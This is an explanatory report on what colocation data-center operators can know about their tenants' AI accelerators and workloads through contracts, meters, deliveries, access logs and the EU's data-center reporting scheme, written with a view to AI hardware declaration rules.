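# What colocation data center operators can know about their tenants' hardware and workloads, and who could declare it

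## How a colocation data center is divided between operator and tenant

A data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers, cools and protects them. Many companies rent space, power and cooling from the company that runs the building and install their own computers there, an arrangement called colocation. Some proposals for governing AI would require someone to declare to an authority what AI hardware exists and where it is. In a colocation data center, it is not obvious who should make that declaration, because the operator and the tenant know different things.

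### The computers and the power they need

The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that servers, the computers that process and store data, use around 60% of a data center's electricity on average, separate storage systems about 5%, and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% in an efficient facility run for a large technology company to more than 30% in a less efficient corporate one. Batteries and backup generators supply power during outages.

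AI work runs largely on accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for training and running AI models. The most familiar are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, which do many calculations in parallel. Some companies design their own accelerators. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), for example, is made specifically for machine learning (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). An accelerator sits in a server alongside ordinary processors, memory and network hardware, so it accounts for only part of the server's power draw.

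The industry measures data centers in megawatts more often than in machines or floor area. The relevant figure for a tenant is the IT load, the power that the computers alone draw or that the contract reserves for them. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts total facility power at 20 to 50% above IT power. It also finds that average consumption is typically only 60 to 80% of capacity, because machines stand idle or need maintenance, so reserved load and actual load differ. *Activating the Colo Model*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises that a colocation contract should define how much power it allots to the tenant's equipment ("critical power") and whether the tenant pays for the power it reserves or the power it uses.

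### Three ways to rent, and two ways not to

Retail colocation is the oldest and most crowded form. The tenant rents a rack (the metal cabinet that holds servers) or a fenced cage, usually in a hall shared with other tenants. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, reports that colocation buildings often have 20 or more tenants, among them online retailers, smaller technology companies and government agencies. It also reports that the tenants' own staff maintain and upgrade the computers and rely on the data center's owner for everything else. In *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT*, the American colocation company CoreSite says that it is responsible for the facility and that the customer is responsible for its own racks, servers, network devices, software and data. CoreSite adds that the provider does not access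 or manage customers' systems. CoreSite is writing to limit its own responsibilities, but its description agrees with JLARC's.

In wholesale colocation, one tenant takes a hall, a whole building or a multi-megawatt block of power capacity. The typical customer is a hyperscale company, meaning a very large cloud or internet firm such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. The division of labor varies more here. JLARC found that in some leased hyperscale buildings the owner provides power, cooling and security, while in others the hyperscale company manages all building operations itself. In those buildings the tenant is also the facility operator, and the landlord does little beyond leasing out the building.

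An operator can leave even more to the tenant by leasing out a "cold shell", which Morningstar's *Digital Realty Trust Inc*, an investment profile of one of the largest colocation companies, describes as an empty building with a power connection. A cloud company can rent all or part of the building and then fit out the inside. Morningstar says Digital Realty has moved away from this business in recent years, toward leases in which it does more for the tenant. Digital Realty's accounts put leases of up to one megawatt in one class, larger leases in a second, and shell capacity in a third with storage and office space. One megawatt is a convenient place to divide retail from wholesale, though other companies may draw the line elsewhere. These are all trade terms, but the European Union has written its own definitions into law.

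Cloud computing differs from all three because the cloud company owns or leases the servers, administers them and sells their use over a network, so its customer never installs a machine. In what JLARC calls an enterprise data center, a company such as a bank or insurer owns and runs everything for its own needs.

| | Building | Power | Cooling | Racks | Network | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
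| Retail colocation | Facility operator | Facility operator | Facility operator | Facility operator or tenant | Facility operator for connections to and within the building; tenant for its own switches | Tenant |
| Wholesale colocation | Facility operator or its landlord | Usually facility operator | Usually facility operator | Usually tenant | Tenant inside its hall | Tenant |
| Bare powered building | Landlord | Landlord for the connection; tenant for the rest | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
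| Cloud service | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Company's own data center | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company |

"Tenant" in the last column means that the servers come from the tenant's side of the contract, whether or not the tenant owns them.

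The cloud row does not cover every case, because a cloud company can also be a tenant. JLARC notes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run their own data centers, lease others, and also take space as ordinary customers in traditional colocation buildings. Neoclouds, which are companies that rent out access to accelerators, can also be tenants, because they often house the accelerators in other companies' data centers.

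### How much computing sits in rented buildings

*Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, puts colocation at 20% of the world's data center capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 48% for hyperscale companies and 32% for companies' own premises. The 20% excludes buildings that hyperscale companies rent, which Synergy counts as hyperscale. CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* breaks down the same data and puts those leased buildings at 22% of world capacity, so roughly 42% of capacity is rented.

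That sum was 32% in 2018 and will be 41% in 2031, according to Synergy's forecast. Colocation in the narrow sense is forecast to shrink to 14% by then, but growth in leasing by hyperscale companies more than offsets the decline. The combined share is more useful for a declaration rule because a landlord with a single very large tenant still does not own the computers, even if it has only one company to ask about them.

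For AI computing alone there is no equally good number. The nearest substitute covers ten hyperscale companies and all their computing, AI or otherwise. About a third of the capacity they were using at the end of 2025 was in colocation facilities, according to DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026), up from about a sixth eight years earlier. Of the capacity that they had committed to or begun building, the colocation share was about 44%. The average covers two very different groups:

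- Microsoft had about 40% of its capacity in colocation, Amazon's cloud business about 30%, Google about 20% and Meta about 12%.
- Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the neocloud CoreWeave were at or close to 100%.

Leased buildings make up about 46% of hyperscale capacity in Synergy's data (22 of the 48 percentage points), compared with a third in DC Byte's. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two firms count different companies, since Synergy also includes large software, e-commerce and gaming businesses.

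Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Four of those five mostly build their own data centers. The remaining 29% includes capacity owned by neoclouds, which mostly rent data center space. A colocation share of about a third for AI computing would fit this evidence, but it would be a guess, because a company may split its accelerators between owned and rented buildings differently from its other servers.

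### Five roles that can be five companies

"Owner" and "operator" are slippery words in a rented data center, because the building has an owner and an operator and so do the computers. Five roles need separate names:

- The **facility operator** runs the building, its power and its cooling. It may own the building or rent it.
- The **tenant** signs the colocation contract with the facility operator.
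- The **equipment owner** has legal title to the computers.
- The **equipment operator** administers the computers and can see what runs on them, or at least who rents them.
- The **end customer** is the party that finally uses the computing.

A bank with its own data center fills all five roles. An online retailer with two racks in a retail hall typically fills four, and the facility operator fills the other. With AI hardware, the roles tend to be split among more parties, mainly because the hardware is so expensive that someone other than its user often pays for it.

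In an invented example, Fenwick Halls runs a data center and rents one hall, with 10 megawatts of IT load, to a neocloud named Bramble Compute. Bramble cannot afford accelerators, so Larkspur Finance buys 5,000 of them and leases them to Bramble. Bramble installs the machines, connects them and keeps them running. It then rents all 5,000 for two years to Quillon, an AI developer, which trains its models on them over the network and never sends anyone to the building.

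Fenwick is the facility operator, Larkspur the equipment owner and Quillon the end customer. Bramble is both tenant and equipment operator. If Bramble had set up a separate property company to sign the contract for the hall, each of the five roles would belong to a different company, and the tenant named in Fenwick's paperwork would be a company that had never handled the servers.

Suppose each accelerator is rated at 1,000 watts. For some types of hardware, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server, networking and storage, so the 5,000 accelerators would have an IT load of about 8.7 megawatts, which is within the hall's capacity. Epoch AI by default adds another 40% for cooling and other overheads at sites other than the hyperscale companies' own, so Fenwick has to be able to supply about 12 megawatts in all. Fenwick can do all its work in megawatts without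 knowing how many accelerators there are.

Fenwick, Larkspur and Quillon each have a contract with Bramble and with nobody else in the chain, so only Bramble deals with all three.

Longer chains are common enough to confuse market statistics. Creative Strategies' *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* describes a neocloud that borrows against a long-term contract, buys GPU systems and puts them in a leased, powered building. A hyperscale company contracts for the capacity, and an AI laboratory uses it through that company. An analyst who asks each company about its computing can count the same rack more than once, and so could an authority collecting declarations.

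Even the largest AI data centers can have different owners and users. Epoch AI's series of record-holding AI data centers includes Colossus 1, which it lists as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its computing through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a model's developer often does not own the chips it uses.

### What a declaration would have to contain

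A declaration is a formal statement to an authority of what computing hardware exists, where it is and who controls it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, explains the purpose of declarations in agreements between states on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. An inspector would have to check that the declared uses of those chips obey the rules and rule out undeclared uses, first by accounting for all the computing in known data centers and then by establishing that there are no hidden ones. The paper uses "declared" to mean self-reported, so a declaration still has to be tested.

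To serve that purpose, it would need to include at least the location, the type and number of accelerators, who owns the equipment, who operates it and what it is used for. It would also need a date, since tenants add and replace machines.

**Location** is the easy item because the facility operator knows it for certain, but someone still has to decide what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. For a retail colocation building with 20 tenants who each own their hardware, grouping by facility operator gives one entry, while grouping by hardware owner gives 20.

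**Type and number** should be reported together because accelerators differ so much. A count without a type, or a figure in megawatts alone, would mislead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of about 818,000 H100s. Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, has less power, 824 megawatts, but more computing capacity, equal to about 1,019,000 H100s. The equipment operator knows best what is installed and working. The equipment owner knows what it bought, but the installed equipment may be different a few years later. The facility operator knows the IT load it agreed to supply.

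Nobody can identify the **owner and operator** by looking at the building. In the invented chain, Larkspur and Bramble know that Larkspur owns the accelerators, because they signed the lease. Quillon doesn't need to know, and Fenwick may know only if someone told it.

Knowledge of the hardware's **use** is divided between two parties. Bramble, the equipment operator, knows that Quillon has rented the machines and for how long. Quillon, the end customer, knows whether it is training a new model or serving an old one to the public. If a rule required a declaration only of who uses the hardware, the equipment operator could make it, provided that no reseller stood between it and the end customer. A rule about what the hardware does would have to apply to the end customer or require the equipment operator to ask them.

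Epoch AI's public database has nearly the same fields, so it gives some idea of how much an outsider can learn when no one has a duty to declare. It gives a street address for 82 of its 96 sites, a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and it grades the owners and users as confident, likely or speculative. Where no company has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI usually estimates it by dividing the site's IT power by the power that each chip needs. It acknowledges that who uses a given data center, and how much of it, is often secret. The sites are also large and conspicuous, and Epoch AI estimates that the database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 78%). Its list of the largest sites by IT power gives a chip owner for each of the first four but not for the fifth, the 473-megawatt DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

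## What contracts and building systems let the operator see

Like CoreSite, other colocation companies say they keep out of their customers' systems. Equinix (2020), one of the largest, says in contract terms published by London's transport authority that it neither manages nor monitors customers' equipment. In the same terms, it offers to unpack, label and inventory that equipment if the customer asks.

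An operator may lack information for technical, contractual or commercial reasons. It has no login to the tenant's servers, so it cannot list the programs on them, read the data or look up who is renting them. It could observe other facts, but the contract keeps its staff out of the room or forbids them to pass on what they know. It could find out a good deal more but does not ask, because its business does not depend on the answers.

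A declaration rule would have to treat these cases differently. A legal duty can't let the operator see inside the servers, so for that information the rule has to apply to the tenant. Where a contract is the obstacle, a law usually overrides it. Where the operator has never asked, the rule need only require it to ask.

### The right to enter and inspect

Cologix's *Master Services Agreement* (2025) is the standard American contract of a retail operator that sells cabinets, cages and private suites. Unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing, Cologix may enter the customer's space "at any time and for any reason", including to inspect equipment and measure power draw. By default, then, the contract permits Cologix to enter every cage and count the servers. The customer has a license to use the space but no property right in it.

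Large tenants usually sign leases and have the bargaining power to keep the landlord out. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) explains that some tenants take on nearly all the maintenance because they want no landlord on the property once the shell is complete. Their landlords may have no staff in the building.

Few of the published contracts require a list of equipment. Logix (2019), an American fiber network company that also offers colocation, lets its customer install only the equipment "listed and described in the applicable Service Order". An operator with that clause has an inventory from the first day, though it goes out of date if the customer swaps machines without amending the order. Cologix instead expects the customer's final power configuration within ten business days of the order so that it can install the right circuits, which it can do without knowing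 what equipment will plug into them.

The operator can also learn about the equipment indirectly from other clauses. H5 Data Centers' *Master Services Agreement* (2024) with The Cloud Minders, a neocloud, requires the customer to insure all the equipment in its space at replacement cost, including its clients' equipment, and to give H5 the insurance certificate. A very high insured value for a small cage would suggest accelerators. At H5's Phoenix site, the customer must also document its capital investment, including leased equipment, because of an Arizona sales tax exemption.

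### What the building's own records show

The table gives the typical case for each kind of record, but retail and wholesale buildings differ a good deal in how complete their records are.

| Signal | Number and type of accelerators | Workload | End customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | A ceiling on the number, if the type is known | How busy the machines are | Nothing |
| Requests for dense power or liquid cooling | A strong hint of accelerators and a rough total | Probably AI | Nothing |
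| Deliveries | Number of boxes, sender, sometimes the model | Nothing | Nothing, unless it ships its own machines |
| Entry logs and cameras | Racks arriving and leaving | Nothing | Names of people who visit |
| Technicians working on request | Exact model and count for the machines they handle | Very little | Usually nothing |
| Network orders | Almost nothing | Volume of outside traffic | Its name, if it orders a direct connection |

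**Power meters.** Operators watch power closely because they sell it. Cologix sells it in three ways:

- By the circuit, in which case the customer may draw up to 80% of the fuse's rating.
- By committed kilowatts. If the customer draws more than it committed to, the higher figure becomes its commitment for the rest of the term, except that Cologix forgives one spike a year if it ends within five days.
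- By the kilowatt-hour. Cologix's building software then adds up all the circuits that feed the customer's space and produces a monthly total.

All three need measurements for each customer, and usually for each circuit. In wholesale leases, the relevant measurement covers a larger area. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains CoreWeave's lease of a building with six data halls. The lease limits the power each hall can draw, which is measured at the power distribution units, the cabinets that divide the hall's supply among its racks. The landlord can enforce that limit without looking at individual racks.

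A power reading gives the operator an upper limit on the number of accelerators, but that limit depends on their type. In the invented example, Fenwick's hall draws up to 8.7 megawatts for Bramble's 5,000 accelerators. Nautilus' *What Happens to Your Colo Contracts When a Tenant Upgrades* puts the draw of a DGX H100, an Nvidia server with eight H100s, at more than 10 kilowatts. At 10 kilowatts per server, 8.7 megawatts could power almost 7,000 H100s. It could also power a hall full of ordinary servers, so Fenwick's meter alone does not prove that the hall contains any accelerators.

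High power draw shows that the machines are busy. Some researchers try to infer the type of work from how power draw varies over time, but a monthly billing total doesn't show that variation.

**Dense racks and liquid cooling.** Ordinary servers and accelerators differ most visibly in how much power a rack of them draws. According to Nautilus, most colocation contracts date from a time when servers drew 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack, and engineers typically designed the halls for 8 to 12 kilowatts per rack with air cooling. Racks for serious AI work now commonly draw 40, 60 or over 100 kilowatts. *From the Cluster to the Circuit*, an article by Equinix managers Frazão and Arnaud, puts the upper end at 200 kilowatts.

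A tenant that wants to move from lower-power racks to higher-power ones has to amend its contract with the operator, because the new racks exceed the power cap. Air from a raised floor cannot cool a 40-kilowatt rack, so the tenant also needs liquid cooling, and it can rarely install the pipes, coolant loops and leak detection without the operator. A loaded rack with its cooling unit can weigh more than 2,000 pounds, too much for standard floor panels. The amendment typically raises the power cap, settles who designs and pays for the pipework, updates the weight limits and adds a surcharge. Nautilus advises operators to require 60 to 90 days' written notice of such a change. An operator that does so would learn of the plan before the hardware arrived.

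Nautilus sells liquid cooling and has an interest in making the upgrade sound difficult, but Cologix's terms support the basic point. A customer that buys power by the circuit and exceeds the limit has ten days to reduce its draw. After that, Cologix can bill it for another circuit, or end the order if the building has no power to spare.

The request tells the operator when the tenant needs the power and how much, and gives it good reason to think that accelerators are coming. To design the cooling, the operator will probably also need each rack's heat output and coolant requirements, which narrow down the hardware model. But a tenant can avoid making the request by leaving its racks partly empty. An eight-GPU server drawing a little over 10 kilowatts fits in a 12-kilowatt rack, so 100 such racks could hold 800 H100s without a contract amendment.

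In new wholesale buildings, the operator gets evidence of the tenant's hardware earlier but may not get it again. CoreWeave's lease with Applied Digital provides for liquid cooling from the start and requires any company that takes over as landlord to have experience with liquid cooling or retain an operator that has it. Applied Digital can therefore assume from the day of signing that the building is for accelerators. If CoreWeave later replaces them with a newer model that fits the same power and cooling, it may have no reason to ask for a lease amendment.

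**Deliveries.** An operator can best count machines without touching them at the loading dock, because box labels usually identify the sender and often the product. Cologix receives and stores packages for its customers as a convenience. STACK (2025), a wholesale landlord, does the same during business hours, but its tenants may also take deliveries themselves, and then the landlord may see only a truck. It may still notice the discarded packaging, since STACK supplies a separate container, at the tenant's expense, for large quantities of server boxes and packing material.

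To keep an accurate inventory, an operator would need to log removals as well as arrivals. STACK's published rules do not require a tenant to report when it removes its own equipment, though they forbid it to remove equipment from outside its own premises.

**Entry logs and cameras.** Each STACK tenant names up to three contacts, who maintain a list of people allowed in. Anyone without a permanent card must show government photo identification, and card readers record entries to the data halls. Equinix also uses biometric readers and offers a separate reader on the door of a private cage. Applied Digital's security includes cameras in the leased premises and round-the-clock guards. With these systems, both retail and wholesale operators can tell that a large installation took place and who carried it out.

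Access logs and cameras cover only people who come to the building. Bramble's technicians would appear in Fenwick's log every week, while Quillon's engineers would never appear. The cameras are there for security, so someone would have to go back through the recordings to get even a rough count of racks.

Operators' staff may see more than the cameras record, because they check how air flows through the racks. STACK notifies tenants when it observes faults in the barriers that separate hot air from cold. H5 requires panels over empty rack spaces and may install them itself, with or without notice. An employee who looks for gaps between servers can usually read the name on their fronts.

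**Technicians who work on tenants' machines.** Many retail customers have no staff nearby and pay the operator to do small jobs, a service called remote hands. Cologix's technicians restart machines, swap cables, report which status lights are on and replace modular parts. Equinix limits the service to visual and physical support, with no access to customers' data. An Equinix technician can therefore list the exact model of every machine without knowing what the machines are computing.

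That knowledge covers only customers who buy the service, and only the machines they ask about. A wholesale tenant with its own team may never use the service. STACK makes its tenants responsible for installing their own equipment, and the work orders in its rules concern problems with the building.

At the other extreme, some operators now also sell the service of running the hardware. According to Frazão and Arnaud, Equinix offers Nvidia systems that customers own and its managed services teams install, monitor and maintain. For those customers, Equinix does part of the work of an equipment operator and must know what it has installed. Equinix has also connected its building software, which records power at each circuit and temperatures around the racks, to the Nvidia software that schedules jobs and monitors GPUs. The article describes data flowing from the building to the computing side.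 Frazão and Arnaud add that building staff can see the cluster react to a fault in nearly real time, which would go well beyond what a traditional operator sees. The article is marketing and does not specify how much detail reaches those staff.

**Network connections.** A retail customer usually orders its connections through the operator. A Cologix customer must supply a letter of authorization to run a cable from its cage to another company's equipment, and if it orders a connection to a cloud company, Cologix can identify the provider from the order. If the customer buys internet access billed by usage, Cologix also polls its routers about every five minutes for the volume of traffic in each direction. It can therefore see when a customer starts moving much more data than before, but it disclaims any control over the content.

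The operator can learn little about accelerators from any of this. The heavy traffic of a training run passes between servers inside the tenant's space, over the tenant's switches. Cologix sells fiber links between its buildings where the customer provides the equipment at both ends, and Equinix does not monitor the cables that connect its customers to each other. A wholesale tenant may bring in its own fiber, leaving the landlord with no traffic records.

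Tenants can also bring in data on physical drives. Shilov reports in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* that in 2025 four Chinese nationals flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives that each held tens of terabytes of training data, for use on 300 servers their employer had rented in a Malaysian data center. Network records like those Cologix keeps would not have shown a large transfer.

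### Who else is behind the tenant

Operators control subletting, mainly so that someone pays and someone is liable. Cologix forbids customers to resell its services without written consent. The *Master Services Agreement* (2026) of eStruxture, a Canadian operator, has terms for resale, but under it eStruxture deals only with its own customer about billing, support and other service issues. H5 allows resale after written notice and goes further than the other two by requiring the customer, on written request, to identify every client that has equipment in its space.

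H5's clause would reveal a subtenant with its own servers, but not a client that rents computing over the network, because such a client has no equipment there. Most clients of a neocloud such as The Cloud Minders probably fall outside the clause. Quillon would too, so if Fenwick applied H5's wording to Bramble, Bramble could answer completely and honestly without naming Quillon.

In wholesale colocation, some companies with equipment in the building may contract with the tenant rather than the landlord. CoreWeave's lease with Applied Digital defines "colocation customers", whose computers CoreWeave may house in its halls under its own agreements. CoreWeave can therefore be a colocation operator itself, and is then better placed than Applied Digital to know whose machines are in the room.

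Most contracts define permitted use broadly. CoreWeave, for example, may use its halls to install and operate computer and communications equipment and for "general datacenter use", which covers AI training as well as email. But operators ask about the workload when it can cost them money. eStruxture's customers warrant that they are not mining cryptocurrency. If the electric utility determines that a customer has broken its rules on mining, eStruxture can end the contract on 30 days' notice and recover any additional electricity charges. eStruxture relies on the customer's promise and the utility's finding, so it does not have to inspect anything. An operator could ask for a similar promise about AI training, but it would be harder to check if the utility had no rule on AI training.

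Operators also ask about ownership because of sanctions law. Cologix and its customer each warrant that no one who owns 10% or more of it is on the main American sanctions list, and each must supply reasonable information on request to prove its compliance. Equinix requires customers to obey export controls as well as sanctions, and it may terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer has not. Both clauses concern the direct customer, and neither obliges the operator to find out who ultimately uses the computing.

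### What the operator may pass on

An operator is not necessarily free to report what it knows about a tenant. STACK's lease requires both parties to keep it confidential, and the terms of Cologix's contracts are also confidential. Bishop and Kuschel note that data center tenants often do not want the public to know who they are, and that some set specific requirements for disclosing their identity to any third party. Naming tenants is less of a concern in retail colocation. Cologix and eStruxture may advertise a customer's name until the customer objects, and H5 may disclose that a customer is in the building and describe its business.

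The contracts are less clear on whether the make and number of a tenant's servers are confidential. Cologix's definition covers information that one party provides to the other, and a technician who reads a label in a cage has arguably received nothing from the customer. Under Equinix's terms, a customer does not disclose the information its equipment contains to Equinix by placing the equipment in Equinix's building. That protects stored data but does not settle whether the label is confidential. eStruxture's standard terms require only the customer to keep information confidential, unless the customer and eStruxture have signed a separate nondisclosure agreement.

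Where a duty of confidence exists, it has an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Cologix must notify the customer first, so that the customer can seek a court order against disclosure, and it may hand over only what it reasonably believes it must. STACK, Equinix and H5 have similar exceptions. An operator can therefore answer a binding demand but may have to refuse a voluntary survey on the same subject. Even then, the operator can disclose only what it knows or can find out, and some tenants have refused to supply data even for reports that EU rules require.

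H5's contract permits one disclosure that comes close to a declaration. H5 may give property tax authorities the names and addresses of its customer and the customer's clients, as parties with assets in the building, and the confidentiality clause exempts such disclosures. The likely reason is that the authorities might charge H5 for tax on its customers' equipment, a situation covered in the same part of the contract.

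## What happened when governments asked operators about tenants' equipment

Since 2024 the European Union has required data center operators to report every year on their buildings and the computers inside them. The scheme serves energy policy and isn't meant to find AI hardware, but it is close to a trial of a declaration rule because it makes colocation operators answer questions about their tenants' equipment.

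### Who has to report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which supplements the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, sets out the rules. They apply to data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, meaning the nominal power of all the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. At the 1.74 kilowatts per accelerator assumed for Bramble's hall, about 290 accelerators would reach the threshold. The threshold applies to the whole data center, so the scheme covers even a tenant with one rack if the building's total reaches 500 kilowatts.

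The regulation divides data centers into three types. It defines enterprise and colocation data centers much as the trade does. In the third type, the **co-hosting data center**, the operator provides both the IT equipment and the building's support systems, and customers run their own software on that equipment. Most cloud data centers would be of this type.

All three require the data center operator to report. In a colocation building, that is the facility operator, so Fenwick would report and Bramble would not. A hyperscale company that rents an empty shell and runs everything inside it would probably count as the operator, so the duty would fall on a company that knows the machines.

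The definition of a colocation customer covers only someone who both owns and manages the equipment. Bramble manages accelerators that Larkspur owns, so neither company meets the definition. That does no harm in this scheme, because customers have no duty to report, but a declaration rule that used the same definition would miss leased hardware.

For each site, the operator gives the name and contact details of the data center's owner and operator, the municipality, the type of data center and the date it opened. The operator does not have to name its tenants or say how many it has.

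### What operators must report about the computers

Two of the required figures describe the power that tenants' machines use. The first is the installed IT power demand. An operator that cannot determine it may instead report the maximum IT load that the building's power and cooling can support, as long as it says which figure it used. Fenwick could therefore report 10 megawatts for Bramble's hall without knowing what Bramble had installed.

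The second is the energy the IT equipment used over the year. Operators normally measure it at the uninterruptible power systems, the battery-backed units that feed the computers, and report one total for the site. They do not need the tenants' help for this either.

The server capacity indicator is much harder for a landlord to report. It is the sum of every server's performance in a standard test, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT). For each server, the operator can use the manufacturer's declared value, a value from a table of processor part numbers, or the value for the most similar configuration on record, instead of running the test on site. Someone therefore has to list the servers and their processors, but only the total goes into the EU database. A second indicator is the total raw capacity of the storage equipment, in petabytes.

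The server indicator does not usefully count accelerators. *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025) explains that the indicator measures the transactions per second a server achieves on the parts of the test that exercise its central processors. Dietrich is research director for sustainability at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and sells research about them. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and the research institutes AIT and Borderstep, also suggests that the indicator may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers.

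If Bramble's 5,000 accelerators sit eight to a server, they fill 625 servers. Those servers would add about as much to Fenwick's total as 625 servers with the same processors and no accelerators. An authority might still notice that the hall used far more energy than its server capacity could explain, but only if the capacity figure covered the whole hall.

Often it would not. The indicators are compulsory only for equipment installed after the European Commission's regulation came into force on 6 June 2024, so an H100 installed in 2023 is exempt. That exemption matters less each year as tenants replace their machines. Colocation operators also have two concessions:

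- They may extrapolate from part of the new equipment, if that part accounts for at least 90% of the new equipment's power demand.
- In the first two reporting rounds, an operator that could not gather enough data could report on part of the site and estimate what percentage of the computer room floor area its figures covered. The regulation set no minimum percentage.

Article 3(3) of the regulation lets a colocation operator collect the figures through an anonymous internal reporting mechanism. Tenants would submit their totals without their names, and the operator would add them up. That could work in a retail building with 20 tenants, though the operator might find it hard to tell which of them had not answered. In a building with one tenant, the operator would know whose figures they were. The article also permits the operator to ask but does not oblige tenants to answer.

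### What the first round produced

The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024. By June 2025 the database held usable reports from 770 data centers, 35% of the 2,199 that the European Commission's consultants estimated to exist in the EU. The Commission's draft revision of the rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), mentions a second completed round in 2025 but does not give the number of reports.

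The 35% is not a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 sites includes an unknown number too small to be required to report. The estimate also relies mainly on a directory that data centers join voluntarily. Of the 770 sites that reported, 608 were above 500 kilowatts, and the rest were smaller or did not state their size.

Reporting rates also varied widely between countries. Germany supplied 335 reports, covering 73% of its estimated data centers, compared with 50% in France, 44% in the Netherlands, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable data. Without Germany, the EU average falls to 25%.

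Operators that did report usually filled in the items they could measure themselves. Each percentage below is the share of reporting data centers that gave a valid answer.

| Item | Where a colocation operator can get it | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | Meters on the building's supply | 96.9% |
| Energy consumption of IT equipment | Meters at the uninterruptible power systems | 96.3% |
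| Installed IT power demand | Tenants, or the building's own rating as a substitute | 93.9% |
| Server capacity | Tenants | Not assessed |
| Storage capacity | Tenants | Not assessed |

The consultants left server and storage capacity out of their analysis. They chose indicators based on what they needed to rate energy efficiency and sustainability, and on whether an indicator raised privacy issues. The first round would have been a poor test anyway, because it covered a year when no equipment was yet subject to the compulsory minimum. Operators first had to report on new servers in the 2025 round, which covered 2024.

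A valid answer could still be wrong. The consultants checked whether each site's energy use was plausible for its installed power by calculating how many hours a year the equipment would have had to run at full load. Only 68.7% of sites passed. Many of the others had results below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

The published averages show the same problem. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power and about 15.5 million kilowatt-hours of IT energy use, which is equivalent to only 905 hours at full load. The averages for Germany alone give about 3,580 hours, which is much more believable. A few sites probably entered their power in the wrong unit, since the EU's median installed power was only 1,287 kilowatts. These errors could be found without a site visit because the operators had supplied two figures that should agree.

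### How colocation compared with other data centers

Colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported, enterprise sites 29% and co-hosting sites 16%. To say which type was most likely to report, one also needs to know how many of each type exist, and the consultants could find that for only a few countries. Their example is Germany:

| Type | Estimated number | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
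| Enterprise | 158 | 95 | 60% |
| Colocation | 203 | 99 | 49% |
| Co-hosting | 168 | 36 | 21% |

These figures are rough. The three types account for only 230 of Germany's 335 reports, and their estimated numbers add up to 529 data centers, more than the consultants' main estimate of 456 for Germany. Still, co-hosting operators reported less often than colocation operators, even though they run the servers themselves. If tenants had been the main obstacle to reporting, colocation would probably have had the lowest share.

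Tenants do seem to have affected what the reports contained. The consultants attribute this to operators' lack of access to tenants' machines and the confidentiality clauses in their contracts, and say that some operators do not monitor the same things for every tenant. An operator with many tenants may therefore be unable to produce a total for the site. Some of the operators and others the consultants surveyed suggested dropping customer-related items, such as IT specifications, because operators may not have them.

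### Missing reports and missing lists

Many reports were missing for reasons unrelated to tenants. According to Dietrich, most countries had not finished reporting for 2023 by the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first deadline. Three had not appointed the national representative who gives operators access to the database, so operators there could not report. Another 21 had not passed the national laws the scheme required. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) advised operators that they had to report even if their country had not passed its law.

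Dietrich also found, from reports published in the Netherlands, that many companies with enterprise data centers had misunderstood their duties. Some may have thought the first deadline had moved to May 2025.

The European Commission's consultants found that no country could say how many data centers it had and that the EU had no comprehensive register of operators, so officials could send reminders only to operators they knew about. The consultants contacted associations and authorities in countries with little or no data and received one reply, which gave ranges instead of exact figures.

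A declaration scheme would have the same problem. Without a list of buildings, an authority that receives no declaration cannot tell whether an operator failed to file one or the data center does not exist. Landlords could help a great deal even if they knew nothing about the hardware, because each could declare its building and name its tenants.

### Tenants who refused

According to Dietrich, several hyperscale companies refused to give their data to either the EU database or their colocation operators. They also told operators not to report on any building where they were the only tenant. Their motive was confidentiality. The operator's report on such a building would reveal the tenant's power use even if it contained no server data.

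One colocation operator told Dietrich that several hyperscale and enterprise customers had also rejected contract clauses requiring them to supply the data and help the operator comply. This is one operator's account, and Dietrich does not name the customers or say how many there were, but it fits the reasons the Commission's consultants gave for missing data.

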